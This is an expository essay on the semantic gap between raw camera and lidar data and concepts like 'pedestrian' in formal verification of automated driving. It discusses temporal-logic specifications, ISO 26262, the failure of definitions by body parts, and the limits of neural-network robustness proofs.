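# The semantic gap between raw sensor inputs and perceptual concepts in formal verification

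## What formal verification needs and what sensors deliver

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system, or a machine controlled by one, meets a requirement. Chip makers routinely use it on circuit designs, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. The requirement must first be written in mathematical form, called a specification. This is easy for a circuit that adds two numbers, because "the sum of the inputs" names a mathematical function. For a machine that sees, people state requirements in words such as "pedestrian", "stop sign" or "closed lane", but the machine receives only numbers from cameras and laser scanners. The semantic gap is the difference between what a program can compute directly from those numbers and what people mean by the words. It matters most in automated driving, because traffic rules use many such words and a mistake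 about one of them can kill someone.

### The three inputs of a verification problem

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the typical procedure. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs, takes as input a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and a property (Φ). It returns "yes" or "no" depending on whether S satisfies Φ when operating in E.

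Suppose the system is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. S then contains the rules by which the software decides to brake, the delay before the brakes take effect and the physics of a car slowing down. E contains what the car does not control, such as how fast people walk, where they may step out and how slippery the road is. Engineers usually set limits on these things rather than try to predict them. For example, E might allow a person to move in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the proof then has to cover every path that person could take.

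A "yes" is valuable because the proof covers every behaviour that S and E together allow, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a million test drives are evidence about only those drives. It does not extend to behaviour outside S and E. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers often verify a model of a complex system instead of the system itself. If the real brakes take 0.4 seconds to engage but the delay in S is 0.2 seconds, the proof is still correct about S, but it does not apply to the real car.

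A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the system in which the requirement fails. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains how a model checker, a common type of verifier, finds one. The checker negates the requirement and looks for a run that satisfies the negation. If no such run exists, the requirement holds. Otherwise NuSMV, the checker used in that work, prints the shortest run it can find. For example, the road might be clear at step 1, a person might step out at step 2, and the car might still be accelerating at step 3. The engineer then repairs the design or discovers that the model or the requirement was wrong.

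### A braking requirement in symbols

People want to prove requirements such as "whenever a pedestrian is in the braking zone, the car brakes". Leahy and colleagues give a similar example, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away".

The braking zone is easy to define. It is the strip of road ahead, as wide as the car's path, that the car needs in order to stop. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and a deceleration a, the strip has length vt + v²/2a. At 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the strip is about 23 metres long.

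The rest of the sentence consists of predicates and some logical glue. A predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, gives as examples whether an object is on a surface and whether the robot is holding it. Temporal logic, the formal language in which engineers write requirements about behaviour over time, starts from whole statements that are true or false at a given moment. These are atomic propositions, "atomic" because the logic does not break them into smaller statements. Two are enough here:

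- p: a pedestrian is in the braking zone
- b: the car is braking

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, introduce the operators that put such propositions in time. G, for "globally", means "always": G b is true of a run if b holds at every moment of it. F, for "in future", means "eventually": F b is true if b holds at some moment, now or later. With an arrow for "if ... then", the requirement becomes

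G (p ⇒ b)

The arrow makes the inner statement false only when p is true and b is false. A run of the car is a list of which propositions hold at each moment, for example: neither; p; p and b; p and b; neither. "Always" means that the inner statement must hold at every moment, so this run violates the requirement, because at the second moment a pedestrian is in the zone and the car is not yet braking.

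G (p ⇒ b) may seem too strict, since no car brakes at the very instant someone steps out. Tumova and colleagues list a looser pattern for requests and responses, G (p ⇒ F b), which requires only that b come at some point after p, so a car that brakes ten minutes later still satisfies it. Signal temporal logic, an extension of the language, adds time limits to the operators, so an engineer can require braking within half a second. A car that never releases its brakes also satisfies G (p ⇒ b), so designers add a requirement of progress, such as "eventually, the car arrives". These are ordinary specification problems with standard solutions, and the simple version is enough here because none of those solutions changes p.

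The logic does not define what p means. That requires a labelling function, which specifies which propositions are true in each state. In Tumova and colleagues' example of a robot moving about an office, a floor plan determines these labels. The kitchen is a region with walls, and the wifi range is a circle around a router.

### Predicates as sets

On the floor plan, "in the kitchen" corresponds to the set of positions inside the kitchen's walls. More generally, according to *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems* (2025), an atomic proposition corresponds to the region of states that satisfy it. A predicate over sensor inputs is therefore the set of all possible readings for which it is true. For an engine with a thermometer, "too hot" might be the set of all readings above 110 degrees.

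A formula for a predicate is a rule that determines whether any given input satisfies the predicate. The simplest rules compute a quantity and compare it with a number. Signal temporal logic is built on predicates of this type, such as the condition that a robot's distance from a router is at most the router's range. A verifier can work with such a rule because it consists entirely of arithmetic.

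### What the car receives

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels therefore consists of 1,800,000 numbers, and there are 256^1,800,000 possible images of that size, a figure with more than four million digits. A predicate over these images is a subset of them. Some subsets are easy to define. For example, "the image is dark" could be the set of images whose numbers average less than 40, which a program can check by computing the average.

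Current cars receive much more data. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes a 17-megapixel camera sensor, with about 28 times as many pixels as in the example, along with lidar, radar and microphones.

Lidar is a scanner that measures distance with laser light. As *Proteus* (2026), a work on compressing lidar data, sets out, the scanner fires laser shots at fixed, known angles, and each shot returns one number: the distance to the first reflective surface along that line. Che, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Into the LidarVerse*, arrange one sweep of the scanner as a grid in which each column stands for a horizontal angle θ and each row for a vertical angle φ. A distance r in the grid converts to a point in space by

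x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ

A shot that travels 20 metres at 10 degrees to the left and 2 degrees downwards hits a surface 19.7 metres ahead of the scanner, 3.5 metres to the left and 0.7 metres below. Converting every distance in the grid this way gives the point cloud familiar from pictures of self-driving cars. Some shots return nothing, and Che and colleagues keep a second grid that marks which measurements are valid. Many scanners also record how strongly each surface reflected the light.

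In their main experiments the grid has 64 rows and 1024 columns, so a sweep holds at most 65,536 distances, and the recordings contain ten sweeps per second. This is far less data than a camera delivers, and the measured points get farther apart with distance. If the 1024 columns cover the full circle, neighbouring columns are about 25 centimetres apart at a range of 40 metres, so a person half a metre wide fills two columns.

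A trained detector turns these arrays into a list of objects. The detector is normally a neural network, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines as a function from vectors of numbers to vectors of numbers, built from layers of multiplication, addition and some simple fixed function. Developers adjust the numbers inside it using large collections of scenes in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the task as finding every instance of a predefined set of classes and putting a three-dimensional box around each. For example, the multi-camera detector in *Foundation4D* (2026) gives each object a score for each class and a box with a centre, dimensions, a heading and a velocity. On its developers' own data it has twelve classes, including person, rider, stroller and animal. None is "pedestrian", so someone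 has to decide which classes count as pedestrians.

Developers also choose the cut-off that turns the scores into a plain "yes" or "no". *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares detectors at cut-offs of 80% and 50%. Even at 80%, a pedestrian who did not exist was reported with 89% confidence. Missing a real pedestrian is more dangerous for the braking requirement, because "an undetected pedestrian is a pedestrian the planner will not brake for" (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026).

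### Where the phrase "semantic gap" comes from

The phrase "semantic gap" entered the study of images through work on searching picture collections. *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a 2000 review by Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, defined it as the "lack of coincidence" between the information that one can extract from visual data and the interpretation that a user gives the same data in a given situation. A user wants pictures of a certain object or with a certain message, but the search system can only compare colours, textures and shapes. Smeulders and colleagues thought that most of the disappointments with early retrieval systems came from a failure to recognise this gap.

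One of their examples shows that a program can be useful without closing the gap. Searching for certain shades of blue in the upper part of a picture separates outdoor scenes from others rather well. But the rule checks only color and position, not whether the blue area is sky, so a photograph of a room with a blue wall would presumably be classified as outdoor.

Smeulders and colleagues distinguished the semantic gap from what they called the sensory gap, which lies between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it. Different solid objects can produce identical flat images, and one object can hide the part of another that would identify it. A pedestrian completely hidden behind a parked van is an example of the sensory gap, because no pixel records that person. Better or additional sensors narrow this gap but do much less for the semantic gap, because a sharper image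 of a person is still an array of numbers with no definition attached. The review also observed that the semantic gap is generally wide in "broad" domains, where appearance varies without limit even among things with the same meaning. City streets are an extremely broad domain. The gap is usually narrower in restricted domains, such as frontal photographs of faces against a plain background.

"Semantic gap" also has other meanings in engineering. In computer architecture, as Patt (2020) explained in a reply to a student, it is the distance between a high-level programming language and the instructions that a processor executes. The gap is small if, for example, one instruction carries out most of a loop. A compiler translates between the two automatically because both are formal languages with exact rules, but nobody has a comparable tool for translating the concept "pedestrian" into pixels.

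The safety-engineering sense is closer to the perceptual one and easier to confuse with it. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between the functionality that people intend and the functionality that the specification describes. It attributes this gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A missing definition of "pedestrian" is one of many ways a specification can differ from what people intended, so the gap could remain even if every perceptual word had an exact formula. The sense that matters for verifying machines that see is the one from image retrieval, with the person writing the requirement in place of the person searching for a picture.

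### The requirement against the instruments

That person can handle much of G (p ⇒ b). "Always" requires a clock and a record of what held at each moment. "If ... then" is a fixed rule for combining truth values. "The car brakes" is a threshold on a measurable quantity, either the pressure in the brake lines or the rate at which the wheels slow down.

The proposition p takes more care because it has two parts, that something is in the braking zone and that it is a pedestrian. The first part is geometry. The stopping formula gives the zone's length from the car's measured speed, and the steering angle gives its course. On a straight road at 50 kilometres per hour, for a car two metres wide, a lidar point above the road surface lies in the zone if its x is between 0 and 23 metres from the front of the car and its y is between −1 and 1 metre. The earlier point, 3.5 metres to the left, is outside.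 All these measurements contain errors, but the errors are in metres and seconds, and engineers know how to bound them and carry the bounds through a proof.

The second part has no quantity to measure and no number to compare it with, and nobody has written a usable formula over pixels or lidar points to replace them. The detector does output a score for "person", but it computes that score with a function that developers fitted to examples. The proof was supposed to settle, among other things, whether the score is high when a pedestrian is there and low when none is.

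## Why "is a pedestrian" has no usable formula over pixels or lidar points

In one sense, a formula for "pedestrian" exists. There are finitely many images of 1000 by 600 pixels, so any set of them has a complete list, and that list is a formula stating that the input is the first image, or the second, and so on. If a panel of people voted on whether each possible image shows a pedestrian, the images with a majority of "yes" votes would make up the predicate exactly. The same holds for lidar, because a computer stores each distance with a limited number of digits.

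A list of every image that shows a pedestrian would be too long to write. The number of possible images has more than four million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about eighty.

Every car that has a detector already runs a much shorter formula over pixels, which consists of the arithmetic of the detector's neural network and the cut-off on its score. This formula may have millions of terms, but it fits on a memory chip, and researchers can encode such networks as logical constraints for a verifier. So "pedestrian" does have a formula, but we lack one that agrees with human judgement, does not depend on the component under test, and can be inspected by a person.

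### What makes a formula usable

Let D be the car's detector and P the formula for "this image shows a pedestrian". A natural requirement on the detector is

for every image x: P(x) ⇒ D(x) = "yes"

If an engineer uses the detector D's own arithmetic as the formula P, the requirement becomes "if D answers yes, then D answers yes". Every detector meets this requirement, including one that answers "no" to every image.

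A second, separately trained network avoids this triviality but may share D's mistakes. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) propose using networks in specifications and advise training them on different data from the network under test, preferably also with a different design. This makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. For example, the public driving dataset *nuScenes* (2020) does not score detection or tracking of wheelchair users in its contests. Two networks tuned for such contests could both miss wheelchair users, and the proof would still succeed.

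The need for inspection comes from safety engineering. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, study how ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, applies to learned components. They ask for at least four characteristics in a specification:

- Abstraction: it covers a large, possibly infinite, set of instances.
- Formal semantics: there is an exact definition of which set it represents.
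- Interpretability: a person who examines it can grasp the limits of that set.
- Reasoning: a program can query it and draw inferences from it automatically.

A network's arithmetic has an exact meaning and covers a vast set of images. Verification tools can analyse it, at least when the network is small. But it is not interpretable, because nobody can tell from millions of weights whether the set includes a person under a rain cape. A collection of labelled training images lacks abstraction. Salay and Czarnecki point out that such a collection is always incomplete and may not represent what the car will encounter.

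The rule for dark images, an average below 40, meets all four demands, so they are attainable. A formula that meets them can still describe the wrong set, but because it is interpretable, a person has a chance to notice the error.

A formula for "is a pedestrian" also needs a settled human judgement to match. Organisations that publish driving data give their annotators written rules, and the rules conflict. Waymo's rules, reproduced in *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026), count someone on an electric kick scooter as a pedestrian. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot and puts electric scooters in another class. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) separates sitting people from pedestrians, while the guidelines in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) count them as pedestrians. *Tracking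 the Trackers* (2017) groups sitting people with mannequins and reflections as objects whose classification can vary with the viewer and the application.

An engineer can resolve these conflicts by picking one convention, but doubtful images are harder. According to *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a label's correctness can't always be determined objectively. In the paper's experiments, leaving highly ambiguous data out of training improved a pedestrian detector, but a car will still encounter such cases on the road.

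### Distances between images

Even with an agreed convention, images of pedestrians do not lie close together in the space of arrays. We can measure the difference between two 1000 by 600 images by adding up the changes in all 1,800,000 numbers. If a cloud moves away from the sun and every number rises by 20, the total change is 36 million. Replacing a distant pedestrian, 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, with the wall behind changes 750 numbers by at most 255 each, or at most 191,250 in total. By this measure, the brighter street with the same pedestrian is at least 188 times as far from the original as the street with no pedestrian.

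If distance is instead measured by the largest change in any single pixel value, removing a person can still count as a smaller change than the shift in sunlight. The shift in sunlight counts as 20. Removing a person in a black coat from in front of a white wall counts as about 255, but if the coat is grey and differs from a grey wall by only 15, removing the person counts as 15.

Xie and colleagues explain that a popular property to verify in neural networks is that every input within a distance ε of a given input receives the same class. A proof for a small ε is useful because it rules out some bizarre errors. However, the property cannot define "pedestrian", because an ε large enough to allow for ordinary changes in light can also include images that no longer contain the pedestrian.

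Another approach is to list the changes that should not matter. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant of a classifier F as a transformation g for which

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Their examples include moving the picture one pixel to the right and changes in snow, lighting, season and clutter. Engineers can state such rules without defining a pedestrian and can use them to generate extra training images, for instance by adding snow to a summer scene. But the rules do not define the concept, because a classifier that always answers "no" satisfies all of them.

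Taken literally, the rule that shifting an image preserves its classification permits only classifiers that give every image the same answer. Shifting a 1000-pixel-wide image right by one pixel 1000 times, filling in black from the left, leaves it entirely black. Each shift preserves the answer, so every image must get the same answer as a black one. The rule has to stop applying when the pedestrian leaves the frame, but stating that condition requires the missing formula for "is a pedestrian".

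### One reading, several possible scenes

A formula over sensor readings always gives the same answer for the same reading. Suppose a person stands in a shop doorway on Monday, a mannequin in the same clothes and pose stands there on Tuesday, and the camera records identical arrays. "There is a pedestrian in the doorway" is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so any formula over the array is wrong on one of the two days. A longer formula or a trained neural network has the same problem, because each is still a function of the array.

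In symbols, let w be a state of the world, s(w) the reading it produces and P(w) the truth about whether a pedestrian is there. A formula F that is always right must satisfy

F(s(w)) = P(w) for every w

Such an F exists only if P has the same value in all states that give the same reading. The person and the mannequin violate this condition because they give the same reading but differ in P. The panel's list of images avoided this problem because its members voted on what each image shows, without checking what was actually in the street.

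More data reduces the number of such cases. With lidar, a system can distinguish a flat poster from a solid person, and with a few seconds of video it can distinguish a mannequin from a person who moves. A person waiting motionless at the kerb is still hard to tell from a mannequin.

Dataset builders handle likenesses of people separately from real people. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) puts depictions and reflections in a separate class. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to search every image for "fake humans", such as statues, mannequins and people on posters, and mark them as regions to ignore. Annotators still make mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found reflections on cars and figures on posters labelled as distant groups of people.

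Some labels depend on facts that a single image may not contain. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a "person" is a human who would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary, and a wheelchair user is a "rider". In the version of the rule that Vats and colleagues reproduce, the annotator imagines that the human moves one metre and stops, and chooses "person" if the human would walk. The correct label for someone sitting on a bench therefore depends on whether they can walk, which a photograph may not show.

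In video, a person's record in one frame can also depend on the surrounding frames. *PanoPed* (2026), a work on tracking people in panoramic video, allows a completely hidden person to keep a position record if the surrounding frames support that position, although the record does not count in the scoring. Two identical frames can therefore have different records.

Under Waymo's rule, annotators leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. This ties the label more closely to the image, which makes it a better candidate for a formula over pixels. However, the labels are a less reliable record of who is in the street, because they omit unrecognisable people whom the car can still hit.

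### How many lidar points a person returns

A lidar takes few measurements of anything far away, so ambiguous readings are common at a distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a lidar used for Waymo's public dataset. It has 64 lasers, aimed at angles from 2.4 degrees above the horizontal to 17.6 degrees below, and takes a measurement every 0.136 degrees as it turns. If the lasers are evenly spaced over those 20 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 0.32 degrees apart.

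A flat object of width w and height h at a distance d spans about 57.3 w/d degrees horizontally and 57.3 h/d degrees vertically. The number of points it returns is therefore roughly

N ≈ (57.3 w / 0.136 d) × (57.3 h / 0.32 d)

A person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, standing 50 metres away, spans 0.57 by 1.95 degrees. The lidar covers that area with about 4 columns and 6 rows, or about 25 points. At 100 metres the columns and rows both halve, so the same person returns about 6 points. Bansal and colleagues give this sensor a range of 75 metres, where the person returns about 11 points, so the 100-metre figure applies to a longer-range scanner with the same spacing.

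A grid of six lidar points, two wide and three high, could come from a person whose arms and legs fall between the beams or from a narrow shrub of the same size. The points do show that something is there. By Bansal and colleagues' formula, a beam is guaranteed to hit an object at 75 metres only if the object is at least about 18 centimetres wide, and a person is wider than that.

Recorded data is sparse too. *Data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians and 2,156,470 lidar points on those pedestrians, or about ten points per box. For children, the average is below five. The nuScenes scanner differs from the one in the calculation, and the averages include people partly hidden by other objects.

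A camera records many more values for a person than a lidar does, but it also captures less detail as the person gets farther away. In the EuroCity Persons dataset, annotators marked people smaller than 20 pixels as regions to ignore.

### A definition by parts

When a pedestrian is close enough to cover many pixels, the obvious way to define one is to list the parts of a body. Salay and Czarnecki try this using sufficient and necessary conditions. A complete definition would be both sufficient, meaning that everything that meets it is a pedestrian, and necessary, meaning that every pedestrian meets it.

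Their sufficient condition, Ped1, describes an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. In logical notation, with ∧ for "and" and ∃ for "there exist", they write

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The last two clauses prevent one leg or one arm from counting twice. The formula has two omissions that are easy to fix. It leaves out the standing posture, and it leaves the head out of "Connected", so a figure with a detached head would qualify.

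Salay and Czarnecki say only that an object meeting Ped1 is very likely a pedestrian. They need that hedge because a mannequin also has all the parts and stands up. A proof cannot assume that every object meeting Ped1 is a pedestrian, since a single mannequin makes that false.

Ped1 is also not a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. Their counterexample is a person who sits in a wheelchair, lacks an arm and has their head hidden behind another object. A clause for wheelchair users would need a definition of "wheelchair", and other cases would need their own clauses. Each of the six parts can be visible or hidden, which gives 64 combinations before accounting for posture. Partly hidden pedestrians are common in city traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the pedestrians in CityPersons were fully visible, compared with more than 60% in Caltech, an older dataset from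 a single city.

The necessary condition, Ped2, is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. Lidar can measure height, so Ped2 comes close to a usable formula, but it also has exceptions. Under Waymo's rules, a pedestrian's label includes a small sign the person is holding, so a demonstrator with a raised placard can exceed 8 feet. The greater weakness is that Ped2 excludes little, since dogs, postboxes and most parked cars are also under 8 feet.

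Salay and Czarnecki suggest using Ped2 as a fallback when the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence. The car would then treat the object as a pedestrian if it is under 8 feet tall. They accept that treating every object under 8 feet this way would be unrealistic. Ped1 and Ped2 together leave many cases undecided, including the wheelchair user and the postbox.

Even with a better list of parts, "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head" are no closer to pixels than "pedestrian" is. An engineer could define a leg as a thigh, a knee, a shin and a foot, but each of those needs its own definition, and a long coat can cover most of them. The definitions must eventually reach predicates that a program can compute from the array, such as "darker than 40" or "an edge between light and dark". Nobody has found a chain of definitions that leads from "leg" to such predicates and still agrees with human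 judgement.

Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science. They propose replacing the logical formula with a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to an image. One such method, the Deformable Part Model, has worked for detecting pedestrians, and people can understand its representation. However, its developers still train it partly on examples, so the definition alone is not enough to identify a pedestrian from pixels.

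Waymo's labelling rules end the regress of definitions by relying on the reader to recognise a pedestrian. The first rule covers every object that can be recognised as a pedestrian and is at least partly visible. The other ten explain how to handle cases such as posters, scooters and carried umbrellas, for someone who already knows what a pedestrian looks like.

A trained model can serve as that reader. Vats and colleagues gave the rules to a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that handles images and text. On 102 images, the system's outlines overlapped the correct ones by 83.5% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either outline. The rules helped guide the model in applying a concept it had already learned from examples.

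### Whether the need for learning proves that no formula can exist

Xie and colleagues argue that writing a pixel formula for a stop sign is "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The formula would have to capture the essential features of every possible stop sign, including position, shape and orientation. If anyone could write it, machine learning would be unnecessary, because programmers could build a detector directly from the formula.

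The argument supports "difficult" much better than "impossible". Engineers' use of learning is good evidence that they have no adequate formula now, but it does not show that none exists. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) make the more careful claim that no succinct, explicit statement of the relation between input and output is "readily available".

The argument that a formula makes learning unnecessary is also weak, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors from 8051 requires a search. Ped1 is similar because it requires six suitable parts to exist somewhere in the image. With 10,000 candidate regions, there are 10²⁴ ways to assign regions to the six parts. A clever program would avoid most of that search, but even with perfect definitions of "leg" and "head",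 engineers might train a network to propose the regions and use the formula only to check them.

Jackson and colleagues design a car's safety system around this difference. The main controller, which may use learned components, selects lidar points as evidence that the road ahead is clear. A small monitor, simple enough to verify, then checks that the points cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The car needs both the learned components and the monitor's formula, which describes an empty path and contains no term for pedestrians.

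If a person and a mannequin produce identical sensor readings, no function of those readings can classify both correctly. This limit applies to learned detectors as much as to written formulas, so it does not explain why engineers prefer learning. On the narrower question of what an image appears to show, no proof rules out a short, readable formula that matches human judgement closely enough to be useful, but nobody has produced one.

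## How the verified-AI literature states the specification problem

Safety engineers in the car industry encountered the specification problem when applying ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard published in November 2011 that Salay and Czarnecki later examined. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012) argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that the standard's methods fail for systems that have to interpret their surroundings.

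### A gap between the safety goal and the software

Under ISO 26262, engineers begin with a safety goal, such as that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. They refine it in steps into requirements for the system, the software and each module, checking each time that the new requirements satisfy the previous ones. Each refinement depends on some knowledge of the world. "Unintentionally" is not a technical term, so engineers might require instead that the car must not brake if it detects no obstacle.

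Replacing a concept with an exact sensor rule can still go wrong. Airbag designers represent "accident" by an acceleration above some threshold in a certain direction. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case in which a pothole produced that acceleration, the airbag opened and an accident followed. The software had correctly implemented a faulty rule. But because the rule existed before the software, engineers could at least study in advance which events it would misclassify.

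There is no such rule for recognising objects. Developers have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving with a classification for each scene, and they adjust the parameters of a general-purpose function until its output matches those classifications. Spanfelner and colleagues call this an underspecified model, because nothing specifies the right answer for images outside the samples. They compare it to fitting a straight line to a few points from a sine curve, where the line can match those points well but be wrong almost everywhere else.

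This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. Module tests can show that each artificial neuron computes correctly, but they give no evidence that the network recognises obstacles. A formal proof does not help either, because the samples are the only specification, and any program that handles them correctly meets it. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore want system-level evidence that the probability of remaining errors is acceptably low.

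Later authors restated the claim with varying strength. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) credits Spanfelner and colleagues with the point that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A year later, Salay and Czarnecki wrote only that perception may not be completely specifiable, and *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that it is said to be "not fully specifiable". The weaker wording is easier to defend, because even the 2017 paper gives one exact property of pedestrians, a maximum height of nine feet.

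### What a missing specification costs

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 engineers can still use without a specification. The software part of the standard lists 83 methods, each with a grade of "recommended", "highly recommended" or neither at four levels of risk. For each level a, they computed a score

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

in which both sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still apply the method and 0 if they cannot. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Suppose a level had three testing methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and one of the heavier methods needed a specification. The score would be 3/5, or 0.6. Averaging the real scores over the four levels gave these results:

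| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an implementation nobody can interpret | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Half the methods still work without a specification, partly because people can take its place. Someone reading an interpretable pedestrian classifier can spot bad logic without a written definition, since everyone knows what pedestrians look like. Testing needs only inputs and expected outputs, so losing interpretability hardly affects it, but that loss rules out about three quarters of the verification methods.

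A neural pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable implementation, a combination that Salay and Czarnecki did not score. A method that still applies when both are missing must also apply when only one is missing, so the detector's scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores are weighted counts based on a yes-or-no judgement about each method, and they do not measure how many dangerous faults the remaining methods would find.

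### The problem in research on verified AI

Formal verification cannot start without a property Φ to prove. In a paper on verified AI that first appeared in 2016, Seshia and colleagues list specification as one of five challenges, alongside modelling the environment, modelling systems that learn, building sufficiently powerful proof engines and designing systems that are correct from the outset. They ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. They answer that writing specifications for learned components is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

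The comparison is apt because human judgement is the standard of success in both cases. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, applies the same verdict to any network whose task mimics human perception. The verdict is based on experience rather than proof.

The difficulty would remain without neural networks. A proof that a hand-written pedestrian detector is correct would need the same definition of a pedestrian, so the verifier would still have no Φ. The hand-written program would be easier to read, which Salay and Czarnecki count as some advantage, but that would not supply the missing definition.

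Leahy and colleagues describe the problem as crossing semantic boundaries. To stop for a pedestrian, a car has to perceive the person in a sensor signal, decide what to do and act. Engineers describe these stages in different terms. In the requirement G (p ⇒ b), the proposition p is about a person in the street. For the planning software, the nearest equivalent is an entry in a list of detected objects, and for the detector it is a score computed from pixels. Leahy and colleagues think verification within any one of these levels may be feasible, but connecting them is much harder. A proof that the planner brakes for every "person" on its list does not establish that the car brakes for every person in the street.

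### What neural network verifiers prove

Researchers do verify neural networks that process images, often for local robustness, the property with a small ε that Xie and colleagues describe. Take one image x, its correct label y and a small number ε. The network f is locally robust at x if

for every image x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε: f(x′) = y

The formula does not require a definition of the concept, because a person has already labelled x as y. It extends that label to a small box of images around x.

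A small example shows how a verifier proves such a property and why the label matters. Suppose a detector outputs "pedestrian" if the average value in a certain window of the image is above 100. In a photograph of a person in a dark coat, that average is 60. Consider the box of all images whose values each differ from the photograph's by at most 10. The average stays between 50 and 70, so the detector outputs "no pedestrian" for every image in the box. This proves that the output is stable, but the output is wrong for all of these images. Real verifiers compute similar lower and upper bounds through all the layers of a network, and they divide the box into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

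With the correct label, y = "pedestrian", the verifier would have found the error immediately, because the photograph itself is a counterexample. On the road there is no label, so a verifier could check only that every image in the box gets the same answer as x, and a network can pass that check even if the answer is wrong. Labels can also be wrong. If an annotator has marked a reflection as a person, a successful proof shows that the network reliably repeats the mistake.

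The requirement still depends on labels when it is applied to all images at once. Seshia, Desai and colleagues give a global version in which the condition holds around every x, which needs the correct label of every possible image. A rule that supplied those labels would be the missing formula. They also give a version without labels, in which any two images that are close together must receive similar outputs. If "similar" means "the same class", only a network that assigns every image to the same class meets this requirement. This is because anyone can turn one image into any other in at most 255 steps, changing each value by no more than 1 per step, and the class would have to stay the same at every step.

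*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the field's common query language an exact grammar, a system of number types and a formal semantics checked with the proof assistant Agda. A query can now refer to several networks and to their hidden layers, but its conditions are still comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and" and "or". An engineer can require the value in row 0, column 2 of the input to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. To require that the image shows a pedestrian, the engineer needs either a formula over pixels or a second network trained to recognise pedestrians.

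The verification tools themselves have become strong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this yearly competition for verifiers used 30 sets of problems with 3,618 instances in all. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

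The properties for image networks remain modest by comparison. The traffic-sign benchmark tests three networks on three images each, with five values of ε. One of these networks classifies 96.45% of German signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, and proofs about pixel changes of up to ε in a few German photographs have no bearing on that difference. The object-detection benchmark uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the camera sensor that Waymo describes has more than 6,000 times as many pixels. The network passes if at least one of its bounding boxes still identifies the same object after every permitted change.

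Another benchmark, MetaRoom, replaces arbitrary changes in pixel values with the changes a moving camera would cause. These changes are closer to what happens on a real robot, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The required answer is again the label of the starting image.

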